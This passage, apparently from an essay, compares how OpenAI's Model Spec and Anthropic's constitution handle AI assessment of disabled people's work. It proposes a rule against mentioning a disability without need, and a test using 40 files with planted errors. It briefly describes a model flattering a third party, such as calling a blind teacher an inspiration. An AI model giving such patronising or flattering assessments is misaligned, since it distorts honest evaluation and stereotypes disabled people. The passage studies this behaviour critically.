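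OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which set out how the companies want their models to behave, cover the assessment of disabled people's work only in general terms. Both discourage flattery. OpenAI wants its models to offer constructive criticism rather than automatic praise, and Anthropic wants Claude to give honest opinions rather than tell people what they would like to hear. Both documents also address unfair treatment based on protected characteristics, but as of early 2026, neither appeared to have a rule about presenting disabled people as pitiable or inspiring.

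A general rule against flattery might not be enough, since a model that calls a blind teacher an inspiration is flattering someone other than the user. It would be easy to write a specific rule that a model assessing a person's work should mention a disability only if the person has raised it or a job requirement makes it relevant. It is uncertain whether models would follow this rule. The instructions that Glazko and colleagues gave GPT-4 helped with some disabilities and not others, and the detector that Phutane and colleagues trained raised many false alarms for some of its labels. A developer could test the rule by running the 40 files with and without it and counting the planted errors the model catches.
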